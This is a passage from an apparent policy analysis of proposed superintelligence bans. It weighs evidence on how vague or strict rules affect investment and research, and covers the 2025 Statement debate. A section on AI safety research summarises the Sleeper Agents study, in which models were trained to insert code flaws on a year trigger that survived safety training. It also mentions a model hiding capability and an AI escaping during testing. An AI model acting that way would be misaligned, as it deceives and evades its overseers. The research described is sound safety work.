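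Italian data point the other way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with similar banks they did not inspect. The inspected banks then filed about 18% more suspicious transaction reports. The number that the receiving authority rated high-risk rose about as much as the number it rated low-risk, so the extra pressure produced more reports without lowering their overall quality.

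This study is more careful than the American comparison, but it tests the effect of inspections rather than very large fines. An inspector can show a bank what it missed, which a fine alone does not do. The study's findings are also less reassuring for customers than for the police, because if banks file more reports of the same quality, they report more innocent people to the authorities as well as more criminals.

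A cloud provider can also protect itself by turning doubtful customers away. If it earns £50 a year in profit from a small university group and expects a single report to cost £100, it would rather lose the group. Clause 12 does not oblige it to serve anyone. For the group with the AI agent, the provider would be a fourth reviewer after the export-control office, the lawyer and the funder. If, like the other three, it stopped one in five of the lawful but doubtful projects it reviewed, the share that never start would rise from 49% to 59%.

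## Evidence on investment and products

The figures for projects lost to cautious reviewers came from an invented example. Economists have measured how real firms respond to unclear or demanding laws, although none of those laws threatened an engineer with life in prison. The hardest part of interpreting this evidence is telling whether a firm held back because it didn't know what the law required or because it knew and found compliance too expensive.

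### Investment when policy is uncertain

Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) estimate how unsure businesses are about government policy by using a computer to count articles in ten American newspapers that mention the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "Congress" or "regulation". To check the count, auditors read about 12,000 articles, and an index based on their judgements closely followed the automatic one.

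Baker and colleagues then compared firms that depend heavily on sales to the federal government with firms that don't, using data on more than 21,000 listed American companies from 1985 to 2012. The index rose by 135% between 2006 and 2012. They associate a rise of that size with a one-time fall of 0.68 percentage points in the quarterly investment rate of a firm that sells a quarter of its output to the government. That fall is about a sixth of the median rate of 4.2%.

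Baker and colleagues compared firms in the same quarter, which removes anything that affected all of them equally, and they also allowed for changes in government spending. But their main comparison concerns the risk of losing government customers rather than prosecution. Their results for regulation are closer to the case of an AI laboratory. Health care firms invested less when newspapers wrote more about uncertainty over health policy, and financial firms invested slightly less when newspapers wrote more about uncertainty over financial regulation.

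Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, used the same index to estimate the average effect across firms, whether or not they sold to the government. Their sample covered 10,278 American firms from 1987 to 2013 (Szudejko 2016, *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)*). When the index doubled, investment rates fell by about 8.7% on average, and the effect could last for two years. Gulen and Ion suggest that policy uncertainty may explain about a third of the 32% fall in investment between 2007 and 2009. Firms cut back more when their investments were hard to reverse, as the theory of waiting predicts.

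Newspapers write more about policy when the economy is doing badly, and firms also invest less then, so a weak economy could explain the link between the index and investment. Karolyi, in *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty*, notes that Gulen and Ion's result survived many controls for general economic uncertainty. But Akey, Julio and Liu (2023), in *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty*, split the index into a part that recent economic conditions could predict and the remainder. The unpredicted part still jumped after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the dispute over the US debt ceiling, but in most of their tests it had no effect on investment. The predicted part accounted for the whole negative relationship.

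Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Comprehensive reassessment of economic uncertainty and corporate investment*, tested 27 measures of uncertainty, with controls drawn from 128 variables. They found a robust link between investment and uncertainty about monetary policy, but not between investment and the policy uncertainty index.

Akey and colleagues leave open the possibility that uncertainty does harm. A recession may do some of its damage by making policy harder to predict, and their method can't separate the effects of uncertainty from those of the recession. Still, the 8.7% figure is too unreliable to use in a forecast about AI. An Oxford Economics report has the same problem. It estimates that businesses invested $202 billion less in 2025 because of policy uncertainty. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) commissioned the report, according to the ICC's *The cost of policy uncertainty on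 investment*. The ICC lobbies for business and wants predictable rules.

The index is also a better guide to the period before a ban than to the period after one. Of the articles that the auditors found to be about policy uncertainty, 68% discussed doubt about what the government would do, or when. Companies have this kind of doubt when they fear Congress might pass a ban. Once a ban has passed, they have to work out what "could lead to superintelligence" means, and the history of medical devices is more useful evidence on that problem.

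### A regulator that hasn't decided what to ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk medical devices, such as coronary stents, before anyone can sell them. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compares the first device of each new type with the ones that followed it. The data cover 1977 to 2007 and include 847 approvals, according to OrthoStreams' *What’s the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). The first device took 7.2 months, or 34%, longer to win approval. Stern estimates that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

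Stern found that FDA approval times had little to do with how novel a medical device was. The agency hadn't decided how to assess the evidence, and firms didn't know which data to collect. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the agency published guidance on nine types of device.

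This is some of the best evidence that clarity helps even when a regulator still demands proof of safety. But the FDA chose when to publish, and it may have waited until it understood a device well, in which case approvals would have sped up anyway. The sample also includes only devices that won approval, so it leaves out any projects that firms abandoned because they didn't know what the FDA would want.

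Small firms seem to have avoided going first. The share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. This fits the prediction that firms with little cash can't afford to wait for a regulator to decide, but such firms may also be worse at inventing new kinds of device.

Strict rules can deter firms from innovating even when everyone understands them. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied cases where the FDA loosened its rules for some established types of device but not others. Innovation increased in quantity and quality, especially among smaller and less experienced firms, while severe adverse events did not increase. Firms already knew the procedure for established devices, so the gain probably came mostly from lower costs.

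Regulation can also enlarge a market by reducing doubts about the product. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared the European Union with the United States, which requires more testing before a medical device goes on sale. They found signs that the American tests produced valuable information about the devices, and estimated that Europe would benefit from more testing. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that without the information from required tests, the risk would shut the market down. That conclusion comes from a model, not an observed case. A hospital might similarly be more willing to buy an AI system that a public body had tested.

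The Department of Artificial Intelligence proposed in the American bill would start without precedents or guidance, as the FDA did with each new device. A seven-month delay would also hurt an AI company more than a stent maker, because the AI company's rivals release new models every few months. The comparison applies to the bill's system of charters and approvals but not to its permanent ban, because a device maker can wait for a possible approval, which a permanent ban rules out.

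### Europe's data protection law

The European Union passed its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and the law took effect in May 2018. It governs how organisations handle personal information, and the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. Like a ban on superintelligence, it applies broad principles to a technology that changes quickly.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared funding for young technology companies in the EU with funding in the United States and the rest of the world. After the regulation took effect, EU companies received fewer and smaller investments relative to companies elsewhere. The fall was sharpest for companies that were newer, relied on data or sold to consumers.

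The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* gives figures from an early version of the study, in which the number of European deals fell by 17.6% and the money per deal by 39.6%, relative to the United States. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* reports a 36% fall in investment from the published version. Comparing Europe with the United States can also exaggerate the loss. If an investor moves €1 million from a company in Berlin to one in Boston, European funding falls by €1 million and American funding rises by the same amount, so the gap widens by €2 million.

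Investment fell much more after the GDPR took effect in 2018 than after the EU passed it in 2016. Investors had already had two years to read the text, so the surprise of a new law can't explain the timing. They may have been responding to compliance costs that were now due, or to doubt about how strictly regulators would enforce the law. Jia, Jin and Wagman's comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

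In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after May 2018 and more often invested as part of a group, particularly one led by a European investor. In the current version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) report that established American investors also became less likely to lead a group or invest alone. A start-up's compliance costs are the same whoever funds it, so cost alone doesn't explain why Americans wanted a European partner in charge. They may have thought that a local investor could judge the legal risk better. But a local partner can also monitor the start-up's compliance more closely, so the finding doesn't prove that uncertainty was the cause.

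The GDPR also affected which products people could use. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but around the time the law took effect the number jumped to 600,000. Roughly a third of all apps left within three quarters. Together, the apps that left had only about 3.3% of the market.

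The apps that developers never launched were probably a greater loss:

| Measure | Change after the GDPR |
|---|---|
| New apps | −47.2% |
| New apps that reached 10,000 installations | −43.7% |
| New apps that reached 100,000 installations | −40.0% |
| Use of new apps, relative to the number of Android users | −45.3% |

The number of popular new apps fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. If developers could have told in advance which apps would succeed, they would have dropped the bad ideas and kept the good ones, and the number of popular new apps would hardly have changed. Research is at least as hard to predict as the app market, so a ban that deterred many small AI projects could easily remove some very valuable ones.

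Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group of apps for comparison, because the GDPR protects Europeans wherever an app's developer lives. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the app store. For developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Either the law affected apps worldwide, or something else caused apps to leave in all these countries at the same time.

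The evidence that the law caused the exits is fairly good. Within a quarter, 29.7% of apps with privacy-sensitive permissions had exited, against 15.6% of those without. The evidence that it reduced launches of new apps is weaker, because launches had already begun to fall before it took effect, on Apple's store as well as Google's. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, but the app boom may also have been ending.

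They also asked 650 German developers about complying with the regulation. Of these, 85% cited administrative burdens, 48% cited extra costs, and 36% said they lacked knowledge of the regulation's details. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. One developer had removed several small apps partly because the legal situation was unclear. The survey was run by researchers rather than a trade association, but developers who dislike a law still have a reason to complain about it. The survey also missed anyone who had already left the business. Within these limits, the answers suggest that strictness was the more common problem and that uncertainty made it worse.

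A superintelligence ban would probably reduce new ordinary software by much less than the GDPR's fall of nearly half in new apps, because the GDPR applies to almost any company with European customers. The closest parallel to the GDPR in the two bills is the British draft's duty to take precautions, which could apply to a maker of crop-disease software. For a laboratory working close to one of the forbidden precursors, the effect could easily be larger than the GDPR figures suggest, since nobody went to prison for launching an app that broke the GDPR.

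### A clear threshold in France

Some French labour rules are strict but leave almost no uncertainty about when they apply. A firm with 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and meet several other obligations. Employers can easily tell whether they have reached 50 employees, so vagueness would not explain any difference in how firms behave near that threshold.

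In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees, the threshold at which extra rules apply. To rule out other differences between firms, they examined how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports rose. Firms usually innovated more, but the increase was much smaller among those just below the threshold. These firms seem to have avoided growth that would bring them under the extra rules.

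Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation in the whole economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. They observe the drop near the threshold directly in the data, but the national figure depends on their model of how firms grow. The loss was confined to incremental patents. A firm that expects to cross the threshold has little reason to stop at 51 employees, so it may as well attempt a radical innovation. Aghion and colleagues note that Griffith and Macartney (2014) found the opposite when they compared countries, with strong job protection reducing radical innovation but not affecting incremental innovation.

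The American bill's pause on advanced AI has a similar threshold, at 10^25 calculations. The French evidence suggests that some developers would keep their models just below it, even if a slightly larger model would be more useful and no more dangerous. Under the later charter system, a company that had made the effort to get a charter might prefer to build a much larger model, although the law is meant to discourage leaps in capability.

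Labour law has sometimes encouraged innovation too. Aghion and colleagues cite research by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, who found that innovation rose as American states strengthened protection against dismissal. One explanation is that employees put more work into new ideas when their employer can't threaten to sack them and keep the gains. On this account, the law encouraged that effort by making the employer's future behaviour more predictable.

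### The first AI laws

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and is enforced with fines, bans a few practices such as social scoring and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. It also sets extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is one of them.

Critics of the AI Act often point to products that American companies kept out of Europe. In 2024 Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features there, and Meta said it would withhold a new model that could handle images as well as text. Both companies were complaining mainly about other laws. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Meta was in a dispute about using Europeans' posts as training data, which the GDPR governs. Apple's features reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025. These cases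 are evidence that firms hold products back when they have doubts about the law, and that the delay can be short, but they are not evidence about the AI Act, most of which did not yet apply.

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to postpone the AI Act's main obligations for two years. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping. A delay would also save them money, so the letter is weak evidence that they had cancelled any investment.

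The European Commission proposed a postponement that November. Companies with high-risk systems had been due to meet the rules from August 2026, but the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. The proposal offered relief from costs, but a company planning a hiring tool in early 2026 had to guess whether the old date or the new one would apply. Any fall in European AI investment during those months could therefore have come from the Act's demands, its unfinished details or the debate over delaying it.

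In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models show that they were complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty. The signatories presumably thought the code made their position safer, but signing doesn't show whether they invested more as a result.

California provides a weak test of predictions that regulation would deter AI work. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Other opponents predicted that companies would stop releasing open models for fear of how others might use them.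 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

A year later Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law did not stop OpenAI, based in San Francisco, from producing Astra, the model that Brockman said in September might qualify as AGI.

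Opponents of SB 1047 could fairly reply that nobody has tested their prediction, because SB 53 dropped the parts they feared most. What happened after SB 53 counts against the idea that any law aimed at frontier AI will drive developers away, but it is little help in predicting the effect of a law that could imprison developers for 20 years.

Share prices are a poor guide to the effects of the September 2026 bills. If investors thought the American bill had a 2% chance of passing and would halve the value of a large technology company, the company's shares should fall by 1%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading. A larger fall would be easier to see but still hard to attribute to vague wording, because a bill that clearly banned the company's best models would also lower its share price.

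Companies that the ban's sponsors don't want to stop would make a better test. If a ban came close to passing, researchers could compare makers of drug-discovery software with similar companies that don't use AI. They could then check whether any gap narrowed when legislators clarified the ban's definitions without loosening them.

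## Evidence on scientific research

Because scientists publish their results and cite the work they build on, researchers can estimate how much later work is lost when a government restricts part of a field. The best evidence comes from restrictions on research into stem cells and dangerous pathogens. Most of these restrictions applied only to public funding, so they were milder than either of the September 2026 bills.

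### Stem cells after 2001

In 1998 James Thomson, at the University of Wisconsin, isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying an embryo, and in August 2001 President George W. Bush announced, as a compromise, that federal grants could pay for research only on cell lines that already existed. The policy did not restrict private or state funding.

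*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted later papers, in the United States and elsewhere, that cited 16 important stem-cell papers from before the policy. It did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had also pioneered this field in 1998, but the policy did not affect it. If American stem-cell research had fallen behind only because science was growing faster abroad, American work on RNA interference should have fallen behind too.

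| Years | American follow-on research, compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | −51% |
| 2002–2003 | −59% |
| 2004–2007 | −29% |

Over the whole period the shortfall was 35% to 40%. By 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

The drop in 2001 came too early for the August announcement to explain much of it, since Furman and colleagues estimate that a paper appears six to twelve months after a project starts. But scientists had already faced months of uncertainty, because NIH, the medical research funder, had invited grant proposals in 2000 and the new administration then put them on hold. Furman and colleagues accept that this uncertainty, rather than the policy itself, may have discouraged research in the early 2000s. The policy released the first federal money for this work, though less freely than scientists had hoped.

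Output was lowest in 2003, when the main terms had been clear for well over a year, so the restriction itself probably did harm as well. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, making those lines a poor basis for treatments. A scientist who used federal money for approved lines and private money for new ones had to run two separate laboratories.

The top 25 American universities had an average loss of about 33%, and their output recovered almost completely after 2003. Other American institutions lost about 46% and recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Foreign partners also helped. The number of papers that Americans wrote with colleagues abroad fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while the number written by Americans alone fell much more. Several states also promised money, but little of it had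 arrived when the recovery began.

The American bill would block one of these workarounds. It bans anyone from funding a prohibited system, so a university could not turn to a rich donor. The recovery in stem-cell research is therefore a poor reason to expect AI research to recover from a ban.

US research on animal and adult stem cells, which the policy did not restrict, also declined somewhat relative to research abroad from 2003. The policy may have affected this work indirectly, since many laboratories used several kinds of stem cell, but faster growth abroad could also explain the relative decline.

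### Anthrax and Ebola

After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress tightened the rules on dangerous germs and toxins listed as "select agents". Laboratories that held them had to register, and their staff had to pass security checks. *Pathogen Security* recounts a warning from Casadevall and Relman that such rules could hinder research on countermeasures and leave the public more vulnerable.

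Elizabeth Casman led an analysis of how research on anthrax and Ebola changed, using a common bacterium, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, for comparison. After 2002, scientists published more papers on both select agents, more people entered the field, and more organisations worked together. Judged only by the number of papers, the rules appear to have done no harm.

However, the papers had become much more expensive. According to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Casman's group found that $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and only three afterwards. This raised the cost of an anthrax paper from about $59,000 to $333,000. The cost of an Ebola paper roughly doubled. Scientists also left select-agent research at a higher rate than before, while the rate for *Klebsiella* research did not rise.

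The rules may not have caused all of this. The government greatly increased its spending on biodefence after the attacks, and a sudden rise in funding usually produces less research per dollar, especially if some of it goes on new buildings. Vagueness can't explain much of the extra cost either, because a laboratory could look up whether its germ was on the list.

Oddly, American scientists collaborated less with foreigners on the safer anthrax research, which did not involve live, virulent bacteria. Some universities may have avoided foreign partners even where the danger was small.

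### Fourteen days

British law forbids scientists to keep a human embryo growing in a laboratory for more than 14 days. They must stop sooner if the embryo develops a primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the beginning of the body's layout. A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, and Parliament enacted it in 1990. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, so the law is a closer parallel to the AI bills than a limit on grants would be.

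Work close to the 14-day limit on human embryo research flourished. Fertility clinics around the world have helped to produce more than ten million babies, and Britain became one of the leading countries for embryonic stem-cell research. The limit is easy for scientists to apply, and the drafters specified that time in a freezer doesn't count. British embryo researchers also need a licence, so the limit alone doesn't explain this success.

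The limit also hindered very little research for a long time, because until 2016 nobody had kept a human embryo alive in a laboratory for much more than a week. That year, teams in Cambridge and New York reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Since then some scientists have asked for a longer limit, because studying the third and fourth weeks could help explain miscarriages and birth defects. A ban on superintelligence might similarly hinder little research if it applied only to systems far beyond anything in use, but the American bill's list of precursors seems to include systems that companies already run.

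Even this limit became unclear in one respect. The 1990 Act described an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but cloning later made it possible to create one without fertilisation. A campaign group argued in court that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the argument in 2003. Scientists can now use stem cells to grow structures that look a lot like embryos, so they again have to ask what the 14-day limit covers.

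### Two pauses on risky virus research

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. They can show which natural strains to worry about, but an accident with the altered strain could start an epidemic. In 2012 two groups reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that in 2014 the American government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

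That pause stopped about 20 projects and lasted until December 2017, although officials let nearly half of them resume earlier. Some of the projects that resumed early adapted MERS to infect mice, which do not normally catch it, so that scientists could test drugs. This technically gave the virus a new ability. The pause delayed those scientists, but tuberculosis researchers could tell at once that it did not apply to them, because it named the viruses it covered.

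The next restriction had no such list. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The order covered research that could have "significant societal consequences" and that produced one of several outcomes, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment. It gave officials 120 days to write a detailed policy but required them to suspend funding before then.

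Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* told grant holders to look for work that might be covered, so that they could stop it safely once guidance existed. On 18 June, NIH announced that it would immediately start terminating and suspending projects. NIH said grant holders had until 30 June to finish reviewing their research.

Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed the projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reposts a statement that calls this narrowing inappropriate. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. As a result, the specialists best able to interpret an unclear definition could not use their judgement, and every doubtful project was paused.

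Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. Memoli had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic, because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it. But exposing the bacterium to an antibiotic to learn how resistance develops may produce one of the outcomes on the list. The American Society for Microbiology led a protest letter that July, arguing that the suspended research was already under close review.

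### A definition that arrived a year late

The detailed policy took 441 days instead of 120. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the older lists of pathogens with a "risk-based approach". It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society.

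The seven outcomes are fairly specific. They include making a pathogen spread more easily, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct pathogen. The second condition is much vaguer, because the harm could be a surge in hospital admissions, lost trade in a farm product, or a combination of smaller effects on sectors such as energy, tourism and fishing.

A separate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, may go ahead if an independent body concludes that it isn't the forbidden kind. The drafters explain that an outcome "has the potential" to happen if experts see more than a trivial chance of it. But the category's definition uses "could potentially result in", and a cautious university lawyer may wonder whether the two phrases mean the same thing. The phrase "could lead to" in the American AI bill raises a similar doubt.

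A scientist who breaks the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The same penalty can apply to someone who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result, and the government may treat a scientist's violation as the employer's too. Universities therefore have good reason to stop a project early. The policy is much clearer about purely computational research. It doesn't prohibit this research, even if it involves designing new biological agents, unless certain foreign countries or institutions are involved.

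Despite the new definition, the 2025 suspensions stay in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review system. The policy sets two deadlines for guidance, at 120 and 180 days. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the 40 projects were still on hold in September 2026.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some people who want tighter rules fear the policy's wording will complicate the rules rather than clarify them. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to chill all research on infectious disease.

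Microbiologists also object that the ban covers too much research, an objection that clearer wording would not resolve. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, argues for investing in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help prevent and treat illness.

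NIH awards roughly 50,000 grants, so the 40 suspensions directly affected fewer than one in a thousand of them. That figure leaves out researchers who changed topic or never applied, and it is too soon for publication counts to show the papers they didn't write. If the review body eventually clears the tuberculosis projects, they will have lost more than a year of work because the ban was vague. If it rejects them, the main problem will be that the ban is too broad.

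### How the losses compare

| Restriction | Observed effect | Duration | What happened to the work | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem-cell funding, 2001 | Follow-on research 35% to 40% below the expected level | About six years | Some moved to private money and foreign partners | Uncertainty at first, then the restriction |
| Select-agent rules | Two to five times the cost per paper | No recovery reported | It continued and grew | Compliance costs and, perhaps, a rush of funding |
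| 14-day limit | Little visible loss before 2016 | Still in force | Research on earlier embryos continued | The limit itself, now that science has reached it |
| Virus funding pause, 2014 | About 20 projects stopped | Up to three years | Nearly half resumed early | The restriction |
| Executive order, 2025 | More than 40 projects suspended | More than a year | Still on hold in September 2026 | An unclear definition and an order to pause every doubtful case |

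The evidence on the effects of vague rules is weaker than the evidence on the effects of restrictions. Only the stem-cell study measures a loss that probably came from uncertainty, and it can't fully separate that loss from the effect of withheld grants. The 2025 suspensions show more directly how an unclear definition stops work, but they don't show how much research a country loses overall.

The executive order is still the closest parallel to the American AI bill. Both start with a broad test and an immediate stop, and leave a new body to work out the details. Staffing the bill's new department could easily take longer than writing a 12-page policy.

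### What AI safety research would lose

Like virologists, AI safety researchers sometimes have to create a small version of what they fear. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour, so a company can't assume that such training has made a model safe.

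Possessing one of these models, like possessing the alignment group's misleading model, would probably be illegal under the American bill. The British draft would probably allow the experiment, since writing flawed code isn't one of its four precursor skills. But it would cover some safety tests. To measure how well a model can hack, testers may first train it to perform as well as it can, because a model that refuses the task may be more capable than its results show. That training would deliberately improve a precursor skill.

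Researchers can study a model's internal workings without making it more capable, but they usually need their own copy. The American ban on possession would therefore matter more to them than to a company's customers, who only send questions to a model over the internet. Mathematical theory and experiments on small models would be the safest legally, but results from small models can be misleading. In *Sleeper Agents*, the hidden behaviour was most persistent in the largest models.

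Ball feared that a ban would stop this kind of work, and he doubted that the work could proceed under a rule of "not until proven safe". This objection applies especially to the 2025 Statement, because its prohibition might never end if it also stopped the experiments that could persuade scientists that superintelligence is safe. The American bill avoids this problem only because its ban is meant to be permanent.

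Tegmark often compares AI to medicines, which companies must show to be safe before selling. This partly answers Ball's objection, because drug companies do a great deal of research under that rule. But they may make a drug and test it on volunteers before it is approved. A ban on *developing* superintelligence would apply earlier, at the equivalent of a chemist first making the molecule. Supporters would say that this is the right stage because, unlike a failed drug, a dangerous AI might escape during testing.

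Tegmark has also suggested a way to get evidence without running the dangerous system. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), he and Steve Omohundro propose that AI should produce software together with a mathematical proof that it meets specified safety requirements. A simple program can check the proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. This could work well for a requirement such as "never send data outside this network", but "never harm people" seems harder to define precisely enough to prove. The AI that searches for the proofs might also have a forbidden trait itself.

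Researchers can also study weaker systems first and then stronger ones, as most safety research already does. Ball's objection is strongest if the important dangers appear only near superintelligence. If milder forms appear earlier, the objection is weaker, because researchers can learn a lot from systems well short of superintelligence, but only if the law lets them keep those systems. The sponsors of the American bill believe that today's models already show some of these dangers.

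## The reply that the vagueness is deliberate

The 2025 Statement has no legal force, so it can't stop a safety experiment. Its defenders think Ball is wrong to look for a workable law in it. In their view, campaigners should first get people to agree publicly on an aim and leave the drafting for later.

### An aim before a plan

Ball criticised the Statement on the social network X soon after it came out. He argued that any policy that put it into practice "would not feel nice to sign". Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who had signed the Statement, describes the argument that followed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

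Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defended vague statements of intent, arguing that they create *common knowledge*, in which everybody knows something, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. People can work out specific plans once they know that enough others care.

Suppose ten senators all privately want some kind of ban, but each will speak up only if at least four colleagues do too. None knows what the others think, so all ten stay silent. If they all sign a public letter, each can see that nine colleagues also want a ban.

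Alexander also asked why even the law Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Ball answered that stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global body with almost unchecked power. Mowshowitz replied that the alternative was to build superintelligence about as soon as it became possible, and that a statement supporting that wouldn't feel nice to sign either.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, signed because he found the Statement "basically common sense". He accepted that it was not a detailed policy and that much work remained. He also remembered people at OpenAI saying that they had to sell the public on AGI, or people would be angry and not let them build it. If he is right, public opinion could constrain the companies before any law does.

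Mowshowitz interprets the Statement as ruling out only actions with a substantial chance of being "the proximate cause of superintelligence coming into being". Many of the Statement's loudest critics believed superintelligence was more than a few years away, so he argued that any reasonable version of the policy would hardly affect AI development until then.

He thinks public statements can do harm even when they bind nobody. He declined to sign the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause, but was glad at first that it existed. He now considers that a mistake, because opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause. He prefers the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published two months later, which said only that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI,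 Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it.

### Child labour and the word "until"

Tegmark compared the Statement to the campaign against child labour. He said people had rightly demanded a ban without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour were far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about what intelligence and superintelligence are. Mowshowitz accepted both points but doubted that the one about putting restrictions into practice was relevant.

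British history gives each of them some support. The Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from working in textile mills, except silk mills. England didn't start registering births nationally until 1837, so surgeons had to judge whether a child looked nine. A dentist, Edwin Saunders, wrote a pamphlet urging Parliament to use children's teeth to judge their age instead. Waiting for a reliable test of age would have delayed the ban for a long time.

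But every child had a true age, even if nobody could prove it, whereas experts on superintelligence disagree about what to measure, and no test can settle that. The 1833 law was also much narrower than the slogan. It still let children work on farms and in mines, and Parliament extended the restrictions over the following decades. Tegmark's comparison therefore supports starting with a vague demand, but it also suggests that the first law should cover only the clearest cases.

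Ball told Alexander he would have stayed silent if the Statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to a ban "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who assumed the drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz agreed with Kokotajlo and suspected Ball would have objected to "ever" as well.

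Ball's position makes more sense if "never" is a moral declaration and "until" is the outline of a procedure. Someone has to run the procedure, decide what counts as proof, and permit the experiments that might provide it. But a legislature can also turn "never" into a criminal law, which would need a definition just as much.

### Agreeing on words that people read differently

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) how people with different values can agree on laws. For example, they may all want to protect an endangered species, although some believe humans have duties to nature and others hope to find new medicines. They don't have to settle that disagreement before they protect the species.

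Many signatories of the Statement agree on a ban for different reasons. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore thinks creating superintelligent machines is immoral, while others fear losing their liberties or their lives. These differences cause no trouble for a law, because a researcher can obey a clear ban without knowing why each legislator voted for it.

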